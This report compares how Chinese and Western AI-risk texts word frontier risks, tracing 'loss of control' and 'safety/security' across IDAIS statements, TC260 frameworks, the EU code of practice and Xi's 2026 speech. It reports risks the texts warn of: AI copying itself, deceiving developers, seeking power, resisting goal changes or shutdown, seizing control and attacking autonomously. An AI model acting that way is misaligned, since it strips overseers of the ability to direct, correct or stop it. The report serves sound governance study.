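# How far Chinese and Western statements on frontier AI risk agree in their wording

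## Which documents are compared, and who speaks in them?

Since 2023, governments, scientists, standards bodies and companies in China and the West have published statements about the most serious risks of advanced artificial intelligence. These include the risks that people could lose control of an AI system, or that a system could copy itself, mislead its developers or help someone build a weapon. Some of the statements use nearly the same words, even though China and the West compete over AI and distrust each other's policies. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They wrote that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself" without human approval. Six months later TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity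 standards, listed AI "conducting self-replication" as a future risk in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024).

The phrases are similar, but the first comes from individuals who were asking governments for a ban, and the second from a committee that was describing a danger. How far this similarity shows agreement depends first on who wrote each text and whom it can bind.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines it by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so the frontier of 2023 is well behind the frontier now. The declaration also includes some specialised systems that could do harm. A red line is a specific AI behaviour, capability or use that a rule would prohibit outright, whatever its benefits. A voluntary commitment is a public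 promise that a company or government can drop without breaking any law. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open appeal to governments, distinguishes the two and calls for an international agreement on red lines that would build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them.

Loss of control, usually 失控 (shikong) in Chinese, means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) covers both "safety" and "security". TC260's English name contains "cybersecurity" and its framework's English title contains "safety", but both contain 安全 in Chinese.

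### The declaration that governments signed together

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the only text in the set that both the Chinese and American governments endorsed. The UK convened the summit and published the text in English.

Sources disagree about how many countries signed, mostly because some count the European Union as a country. The list under the declaration names 28 countries and the EU. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), first gives 28 countries "including" the EU and later, correctly, 28 countries "as well as the EU". New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries plus the EU. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, gives "thirty countries", which is correct only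 if the EU counts as a country.

The declaration is not legally binding. The governments "affirm" and "resolve", but they set no deadline or penalty, and each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

### The scientists' statements

IDAIS began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, just before the Bletchley summit. Four computer scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In the first statement, which Russell's research centre published as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the signatories mainly asked for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI. They also warned that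 future systems might escape human control.

The second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the red lines. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names the hosts as the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed this time. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance also signed, according to IDAIS's list of signatories.

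In Venice in September 2024, the group turned from red lines to the institutions that might enforce them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to make developers demonstrate that their systems would not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. It called companies' existing policies a "patchwork of voluntary commitments".

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners, and dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the resulting statement, calls it the "Shanghai Consensus" in its *Special Edition* (2025). The name is easy to confuse with the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), a separate text that the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published.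 IDAIS publishes all four of its statements in English and Chinese.

A statement issued in Beijing with famous Chinese signatories is not necessarily an official Chinese position, and these statements are not. Chinese officials were their audience. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and company heads, and in Shanghai they again took a finished statement to officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials in Beijing expressed "enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account of the response to their own proposal. No Chinese ministry appears among the signatories' affiliations, which are mostly universities, laboratories and companies. The signatory closest to government is Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and communications regulator, who signed in Venice.

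Still, the Chinese signatories have ties to the government. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Concordia AI, an official of China's main economic planning agency said in 2025 that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". People with that kind of access can bring an idea to the leadership, but they can't commit the state to it, just as Bengio's signature doesn't commit Canada.

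AGORA, an American database of AI laws and policies, labels the Beijing statement "enacted". For a text like this, the word means only that the group adopted it.

### What TC260 can and cannot require

The TC260 frameworks are much closer to the Chinese state. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a reprint by a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

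Each edition of TC260's framework covers more than the last. The first had two classes of risk, those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 added a third class for wider effects on society and five grades of severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 has much more on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) that state-affiliated research bodies, including one that belongs to the CAC, helped to draft version 3.0 alongside companies.

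None of the three editions is law. The Carnegie researchers describe version 2.0 as "not a binding regulatory document", but add that it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, similarly says that companies need not follow version 3.0, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee products.

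A TC260 framework has less formal force than a Chinese law or national standard. A law comes from the national legislature and binds everyone within its scope. A mandatory national standard binds the firms it covers, and China has had one for labelling AI-generated content since September 2025. Recommended national standards rank below these. They include the basic safety requirements for generative AI services, which two state agencies issued in April 2025 and which took effect that November. Even for these requirements, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted, in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese firms compete so fiercely.

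China may be preparing firmer rules. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, calling on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. That August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

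The latest edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, version 3.0 (2026), is not binding, but a Chinese regulator or company would probably read its fifth governing principle as settled policy because it closely follows a speech by President Xi Jinping. Speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control"; MIRI quotes the passage in English. Two months later, TC260 wrote the same series of measures into the principle, almost clause for clause.

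TC260 supplies its own English translations of all three editions, which makes them easier to compare than most Chinese policy texts. But the translation is not always consistent. The contents pages of version 3.0 translate 衍生 as "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another. An argument that depends on a single English word should therefore be checked against the Chinese original.

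### Initiatives, plans and speeches

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is the earliest text in the set that states a position in the Chinese government's own name. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, and the foreign ministry published it two days later. China then sent it to the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) is available in the UN's six official languages, more than any other Chinese text in the set. The initiative is a proposal from one state to the others, and no one else signed it.

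It is harder to say who speaks in the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which is official but has no clear owner. Concordia AI points out that the plan was released under the World AI Conference's name, that no central government body issued it directly, and that no agency is in charge of carrying it out. However, the foreign ministry posted the plan on its website, and MIRI treats it as the ministry's own statement. The plan contains 13 proposals, some of them quite concrete, such as shared platforms for safety testing.

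China's fifteenth five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, has clearer official backing, since the National People's Congress approved it in March 2026. It guides ministries and local governments and carries more political weight than anything from TC260, but such plans set priorities and leave the detailed duties of AI developers to other rules.

Leaders' speeches are not legally binding, though officials treat them as direction. The public record of them is also incomplete. Premier Li Qiang argued at the 2025 World AI Conference that humans should always control AI, but the government published only a summary of his speech. English-language collections of quotations can be selective, and MIRI chose the quotations in its collection to show that China is willing to cooperate.

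### Western laws and company policies

After Bletchley there is no Western counterpart to this set. The European Union has the AI Act of 2024, which binds anyone who places AI systems on the EU market, and a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes a uniform set of rules that intervene only where risk is too high. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but California adopted a statute in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York adopted its own law that December.

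The comparison also includes companies' safety policies. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish theirs, as ministers told the UK Parliament. Anthropic had issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks over the next eight months. Each company writes its own policy and can revise it.

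| Text | Author | Signatories | Whom it binds | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments at the summit; UK as host | 29 countries and the EU | Nobody in law; a political pledge | English |
| IDAIS statements, 2023–2025 | Scientists and policy experts | Individuals | Nobody | English, Chinese |
| TC260 frameworks, 2024–2026 | TC260, under CAC guidance | None | Nobody directly; a benchmark for regulators | Chinese, with TC260's English |
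| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Chinese government | None | Nobody; a proposal to other states | Six UN languages |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | World AI Conference | None | Nobody | Chinese, English |
| Fifteenth five-year plan, 2026 | Chinese leadership; legislature approved it | None | Ministries and local governments, as policy | Chinese |
| Chinese leaders' speeches | The leader's office | None | Nobody in law; officials follow them | Chinese; English for some |
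| EU AI Act, 2024 | EU legislature | None | Companies and others active in the EU market | All EU languages |
| California and New York laws, 2025 | State legislatures | None | The largest AI developers | English |
| Western company frameworks, from 2023 | Each company | None | The company, mostly by its own promise | English |

Chinese firms have also made safety commitments, with 22 signing a voluntary set by July 2025. That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk framework much like those of the Western developers. Phrases in Chinese texts can often be traced to the central leadership, as with Xi's sentence and TC260's fifth principle, whereas Western texts have no such common source. At the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, for example, the American representative talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty, and the European Commission delivered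 a separate statement for the EU, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The choice of Western document can therefore decide the result before anyone compares the wording. A TC260 framework is a state committee's guidance for a whole industry, while the EU AI Act is law and Anthropic's policy is one firm's account of what it intends to do.

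## How can agreement between two texts be measured, and what have comparisons found?

Two texts can agree in one respect and disagree in another. A scientist in Beijing and a lawmaker in California may both write that AI-enabled cyberattacks are dangerous, and still differ about which attacks they mean, how much damage is too much and who has to prevent it. Five tests keep these points apart:

1. **Same subject:** both texts are about the same risk.
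2. **Same meaning:** their authors understand the same thing by it.
3. **Same threshold:** they put the limit of what is acceptable in the same place.
4. **Same duty:** they ask the same thing of the same people.
5. **Same means of checking:** an outsider could use the same test to find out whether anyone had crossed the limit.

These levels of agreement were devised for this report, and none of the works compared here uses them. The later levels are usually harder to reach, but the order isn't strict. Two governments can both require developers to test their models before release without agreeing on what result counts as a failure.

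### Cyberattacks at the five levels

Cyberattacks are a good test case because scientists, governments and TC260 have all written about them. The Beijing statement of IDAIS is the most specific and rules out any system that can carry out cyberattacks by itself and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Governments wrote in the Bletchley Declaration that they were "especially concerned" about frontier AI risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. TC260 listed the abuse of AI for cyberattacks in version 1.0 of its framework, including finding software vulnerabilities, cracking passwords and writing malicious code.

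| Level | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Bletchley, 2023 | TC260 version 1.0, 2024 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI cyberattacks | Cybersecurity risks of frontier AI | Abuse of AI for cyberattacks | Yes |
| Meaning | Attacks that a system carries out by itself | Misuse, and problems of control | People using AI to attack | Partial |
| Threshold | Serious financial loss or equivalent harm | None specific to cyberattacks | None | No |
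| Duty | Developers prove safety; states register the largest models | Developers bear a special responsibility for safety | The state grades AI systems and registers some of them | No |
| Checking | International audits, evaluations, mathematical proofs | Safety testing, with details left to each country | Testing and assessment by level of risk | No |

The scientists in Beijing were writing about a system that attacks on its own, whereas TC260 describes a person using AI to launch automated attacks. A developer could prevent everything on TC260's list by stopping hackers from misusing a model, and still have a model that attacks on its own.

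Only the Beijing statement has a threshold for cyberattacks, and it is vague. The scientists named no sum of money and did not explain what kind of harm is equivalent to a financial loss. They also set the threshold by what a system can do, so a developer could cross it before any attack took place.

IDAIS met for a fifth time in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the resulting statement in both languages. The signatories wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and they expected groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year. The Beijing wording is too vague to tell whether any of these systems had crossed the red line. Two years after proposing that line, IDAIS was still asking for it to be defined exactly.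 The London signatories asked governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for cyber capabilities and to write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

All three texts mention testing, but none specifies a test or a result that would count as a failure. The London statement recommends that each leading AI country build its own capacity to evaluate models for cyberattack capabilities, which could leave the United States and China with results that nobody can compare.

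### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation causes the most trouble at the second level. In English, AI safety usually means preventing an AI system from causing harm, including by accident or by acting against its developers' intentions, while security usually means protecting a system or a country from deliberate attack. The Chinese word 安全 covers both, so a translator has to choose, and the English version can look closer to Western usage than the Chinese does.

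Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, for example, defines 安全护栏 ("safety guardrails" in the English text) as 安全控制措施 ("safety control measures") that find and block risks in a model's inputs and outputs. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reprints the definition. TC260 names two risks, data leakage and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. Western engineers would call both security problems, but an English-speaking reader who saw "safety guardrails" would probably think of a model that refuses to help with a bioweapon. TC260 also wants the guardrails to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety" of the content a model generates, and in China compliance includes obeying the rules on political content.

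"Security guardrails" would have been just as accurate a translation. It would also have looked much less like agreement with Western AI safety researchers.

The same framework translates 安全 as "safe" in "safe, reliable, and controllable" and as "security" in "peace and security". Both choices are reasonable in context, though the meaning of "controllable" is also open to question. Others have translated the title differently from TC260. China Daily (2024) described version 1.0 as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short news item from a legal information service, uses "safety" in its headline and "Security" in its first sentence for the same document.

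Translation from English into Chinese can also lose distinctions. The London statement distinguishes biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents) from biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse), but the official Chinese translation uses 生物安全 for both. Comparing what each author lists under a term is therefore safer than comparing the terms themselves.

### What 44 documents had in common

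In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by having researchers fluent in both languages read the originals. They presented the paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents: government rules and standards, company white papers, and the technical reports that developers publish with new models. They sorted 430 quotes from these documents into eight kinds of risk and thirteen approaches to governance, using categories adapted from the AGORA database.

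Two of the researchers then rated each category separately. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed a common understanding, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
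| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Building new rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two strong overlaps on risk concern ordinary product quality, specifically whether users know what a system is doing and whether it works. Siddiqui and colleagues also found less agreement on remedies than on risks, with weak overlap in five of the thirteen governance approaches but only one of the eight risk categories. The cyberattack example fits this pattern, since the texts address the same subject but don't impose the same duty.

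The category that matters most for frontier AI is dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could threaten national security on a large scale. It got a "moderate", but this one grade covers several quite different findings:

- **Weapons:** Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the American authors wrote about them more often.
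- **Cyberattacks:** There was some common ground. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered autonomous cyber capabilities, while a TC260 standard on generative AI mentioned people using AI to write malware. This is the same difference in meaning as between IDAIS and TC260.
- **Persuasion:** American developers worried about models that could manipulate people, and the Chinese documents showed little recognition of this risk.
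- **Autonomy:** There was "some evidence" of Chinese concern about self-replication and about systems that evade human oversight, but Americans discussed both far more.

The last finding is out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues gathered their documents five months before TC260 published version 1.0, which warns about self-replication. Many of the American quotes came from Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. A repeat of the study would probably find more about loss of control in Chinese documents and less in those of the US federal government.

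The choice of documents also affected the result. Of the 189 American quotes, 161 came from the executive branch, while 115 of the 241 Chinese quotes came from companies. On some points the study therefore compares the White House with Alibaba or Tencent. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the IDAIS statements could raise the score.

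The two coders settled their disagreements by discussion, and the team did not calculate a formal measure of how often they agreed. Some cases were ambiguous. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the topic under "content security", in a group of illegal content that included gambling and pornography. One coder could reasonably read this as concern about chemical weapons and another as censorship.

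The academy's tests also show how two countries can both favour evaluation but check for different things, so that a model could pass either country's test and fail the other's. The academy's evaluators looked at whether a model produced forbidden content. Biden's order was about whether AI makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone.

### The four shared risks and the 10²⁶ tier

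In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, made a more ambitious claim in *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report on AI governance in the United States, China, the EU and five other countries. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the report finds that four extreme risks are getting more attention across these countries: offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control.

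Strategic Foresight Group has a stake in this result. According to its *Existential Risks* (2026), the group has worked since January 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, on "developing convergence" between countries with substantial AI capabilities. The report argues for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The four risks therefore come from an advocate's reading of the evidence, though that doesn't make them wrong.

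Most of the convergence is at the first level. The summary that ICT4Peace published says that governments describe the risks in different terms, such as "existential", "frontier" and "catastrophic", but agree in their underlying concerns. The report's conclusion about regulation is also more modest than its title. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) summarises the conclusion as saying that AI governance is becoming "increasingly multipolar" and reflects regional priorities.

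The inclusion of manipulation in a list of shared risks is surprising, because Siddiqui and colleagues found little about persuasion in Chinese documents. The two years between the studies may explain some of the difference. But China has long regulated algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. A coder would count this as the same risk only if they equated a government's fear of losing control over public opinion with a fear of AI manipulating citizens.

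The most specific claim concerns a threshold for training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. It comes from GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article about the report. The article first appeared on the Forbes website, and GCSP, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, co-hosted the report's launch. According to the article, TC260's framework has a dedicated tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations. South Korea has roughly the same reference point. If the claim were right, China and a Western-aligned country would agree at the third level, on a number.

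TC260's own scheme does not seem to contain this tier. In version 1.0, TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", but gave no figure. According to SESEC, version 2.0 graded risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application; SESEC mentions no compute figure either. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists the same three factors, calls the system "relatively high-level", and adds that TC260 asked for help drafting a formal grading standard ten days after releasing version 2.0. In an announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's internet regulator said only that the new version was "exploring risk grading methods".

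Version 3.0 can't be the source, because TC260 published it two months after the article. The figure appears in Biden's order, which required developers to notify the government about models trained above 10²⁶ operations. Chinese scholars have also proposed laws that would register models above some compute threshold. The article may have merged one of these with TC260's framework. The tier is best treated as a mistake unless someone can point to the clause that sets it.

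Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, was more careful at the launch. ICT4Peace quotes him as saying that countries "can agree on" a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. This is a proposal, so it doesn't show that any country has adopted the threshold.

The GCSP article also describes testing before release as the strongest point of agreement, but its examples differ greatly in what they require of developers. The American example is a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The main Chinese example is the framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which is not a government rule.

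### How much a silence counts

A researcher who counts mentions also has to decide what a missing mention means. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues report that a 2024 version of TC260's standard on generative AI mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, and that TC260 removed the passage in a later draft. Anyone who counted only the later draft would score it the same as a text whose writers had never thought about such weapons. The deletion shows that someone at TC260 had considered the subject, but not why they removed the passage.

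A subject may also be missing because the authorities deal with it elsewhere. Privacy was the only risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap, but their set of documents did not include China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law. They acknowledge that they may have missed agreement in related laws like this one. In other countries, governments may leave out a subject because of the state of the local AI industry. Founding Fuel quotes the Strategic Foresight Group as saying that some governments avoid discussing extreme risks because the perception of risk "varies depending on the level of AI development".

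Counting also gives every mention the same weight. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer note that it is unclear how the Communist Party ranks them. They find that the main reason for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. A warning about loss of control in TC260's non-binding framework would add one quote to the Chinese total, just as a binding content rule would.

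## Do the two sides mean the same thing by losing control of AI?

People use "loss of control" of AI for quite different events, so a count of mentions, which would now put China and the West close together, can't show whether they mean the same thing. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines the term, TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle in 2025, and Xi Jinping used the term in a speech in July 2026. It can describe a self-driving car that swerves because a sensor has failed, or an AI system that stops its developers from switching it off. Chinese officials also use a related word, 可控 (kekong, "controllable"), for things that have little to do with either kind of event.

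### The Western and joint wording

The Bletchley Declaration lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" separately from intentional misuse. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, so the phrase concerns a system that acts against its makers' wishes. The wording is very mild, and "issues of control" could mean a chatbot that ignores instructions or a system that nobody can stop. Because the declaration is in English, China endorsed it without having to choose a Chinese term.

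The EU's code of practice, from July 2025, is much more precise. Loss of control is one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess if they sign the code. The code defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists where the risk might come from, including misalignment, self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. At least one developer copied the definition into its safety framework for the code.

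The EU defines loss of control by what people can still do about a model. A malfunctioning model would meet the definition if nobody could correct it or turn it off, even if it had no aims of its own.

Western usage isn't uniform, though. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at definitions from the AI literature and from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, then proposed its own scale, which runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

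Chinese and Western scientists also addressed the risk jointly in March 2024, when the IDAIS signatories declared in Beijing that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This prohibits conduct, whereas the EU definition describes a situation. The signatories gave no rule for deciding which increases are undue. They presumably did not want to forbid an AI agent from renting extra computing power with its owner's permission, even though doing so increases its resources.

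Two months later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), published in *Science*, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". "Irreversible" makes this narrower than the EU's definition. A model that ignored its developers for an afternoon before they shut it down might meet the EU's definition but would not meet this one. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan were co-authors, so some of China's best-known AI experts had used the term in this sense less than four months before TC260 published its first framework.

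### TC260's warning in 2024 and 2025

Version 1.0 of the framework has one sentence on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". In it, TC260 warned that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The sentence is the last entry in the list of risks, under ethics, after discrimination and the disruption of traditional views on jobs and childbearing.

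TC260 also used the term "loss of control" in version 1.0, but for more ordinary faults. The English text that SESEC reprinted lists it with "performance degradation" and "interruption" as faults that misuse or an outside attack might cause in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. The passage about AI seizing control does not use the term.

In version 2.0, TC260 kept the list of dangers and added a cause, a sudden and unexpected "leap" (跃迁) in intelligence. In the English that Tsinghua CISS reprints, the leap enables AI to copy itself and develop self-awareness, which "could drive AI to seek external power". The Chinese lists these events one after another as things that cannot be ruled out (不排除), without saying that one leads to the next. The ending is also softer than in 2024, since AI now competes with humanity for control instead of trying to seize it.

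TC260's passage and the EU code both list self-replication and power-seeking. TC260's passage adds self-awareness, while the EU's list of risk sources adds deception and resistance to new goals. This is a difference in meaning, because a model could resist correction without being aware of anything. An engineer can test for resistance by trying to change the model's goals, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness, so an evaluator who took TC260's passage literally might wait indefinitely for evidence of it.

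The bigger change in version 2.0 was a new governing principle, "trustworthy application and prevention of loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). In the Chinese text, TC260 calls for strict precautions against risks of loss of control (失控风险) that threaten human survival and development. TC260's English version translates this term as "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any risk that nobody has dealt with. Here, unlike with "safety guardrails", the translation makes TC260's position look further from that of Western researchers than it is.

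TC260 attached some measures to the principle:

- **Human decisions:** Sheehan and Singer point to a new appendix that calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final say.
- **Emergency stops:** For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".
- **Testing:** Developers should test regularly for potential loss-of-control risks. The English has "will be required to", but the Chinese (开发者定期进行测试) contains no word for "required".

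Chinese experts who explained the new version to the public treated all this as important. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new version a "major leap". Wang wrote on the internet regulator's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, went further. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Both were promoting the framework, but they wrote in Chinese for Chinese readers, so their interpretation is unlikely to have been aimed at foreigners.

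### A word without a settled definition

Even so, TC260 used 失控 for a different danger in the same document. Version 2.0 has an entry on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The fear is that terrorists will get the knowledge from an AI system. In that case, the system does what its user wants, but the state loses control of dangerous information.

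In the Tsinghua glossary in December 2025, Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who shares a name with China's premier, found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI and proposed one. Under Li's definition, control is lost if either the system fails to operate according to human-intended objectives or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

The second half is close to the EU definition, but the first half is far broader, because any serious bug makes a system miss its intended objectives. A translation program that garbles a contract would count as a loss of control, even though its owner could close it at any moment. Chinese grammar makes the confusion easier, since 人工智能失控 does not specify who has lost control of what. TC260's translators at one point rendered the phrase as incidents "where AI loses control", which implies that the AI was the one in control.

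Li also suggested borrowing two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the acts in question. A company that trains an AI agent and sets its tasks might have overall control of it. But the company would lack effective control over any step the agent chose for itself, so by this stricter test most AI agents are already out of control.

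### Human control in China's diplomatic texts

Chinese diplomats expressed a version of this idea before either Bletchley or TC260. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". MIRI quotes Zhang as saying that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Among early Chinese statements, the stop-button wording is the closest to the EU's "shut down".

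Three months later, the Global AI Governance Initiative used broader wording, calling on organisations that develop AI to ensure that it "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The phrase appears in a sentence about making AI explainable, predictable and traceable, and the initiative does not use the term 失控 (loss of control).

The phrase about human control then disappeared from some of China's main international texts. In November 2025, China (2025) sent a UN commission on science and technology four documents in both languages: the initiative, the Shanghai Declaration of 2024, a plan to help developing countries with AI, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Only the initiative contains the phrase, and none of the four contains 失控. The Shanghai Declaration comes closest, with a line about using AI to prevent AI risks under "human decision-making and supervision". The Action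 Plan uses only 可控, in lists of qualities such as "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness".

This omission is weak evidence that China's position has changed. Premier Li argued for human control at the conference where the Action Plan was released, and TC260 included the phrase in its new principle seven weeks later. The Action Plan is mostly about spreading AI to more countries and industries, and frightening scenarios may have seemed out of place in it.

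China's domestic plans do little to clarify what loss of control means either. The national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, puts AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, which shows that officials take the subject seriously, but it does not define the term. In its October 2025 proposals for the fifteenth five-year plan, the Communist Party called for better laws, policies, norms for use and ethical guidelines on AI.

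| Text | Loss of control (失控) | "Always under human control" | Controllable (可控) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| TC260 version 2.0, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chair's Statement, July 2026 (English) | No | Yes | Of data only |

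### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Much of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), was about growth, open-source AI and help for developing countries. The second of its four main points was about risk. Xi said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity", and that countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously and always keep it under human control.

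The word 失控 ("loss of control") comes near the end. In the official English, Xi calls on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, he also ties the danger to the speed of technical progress: the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures.

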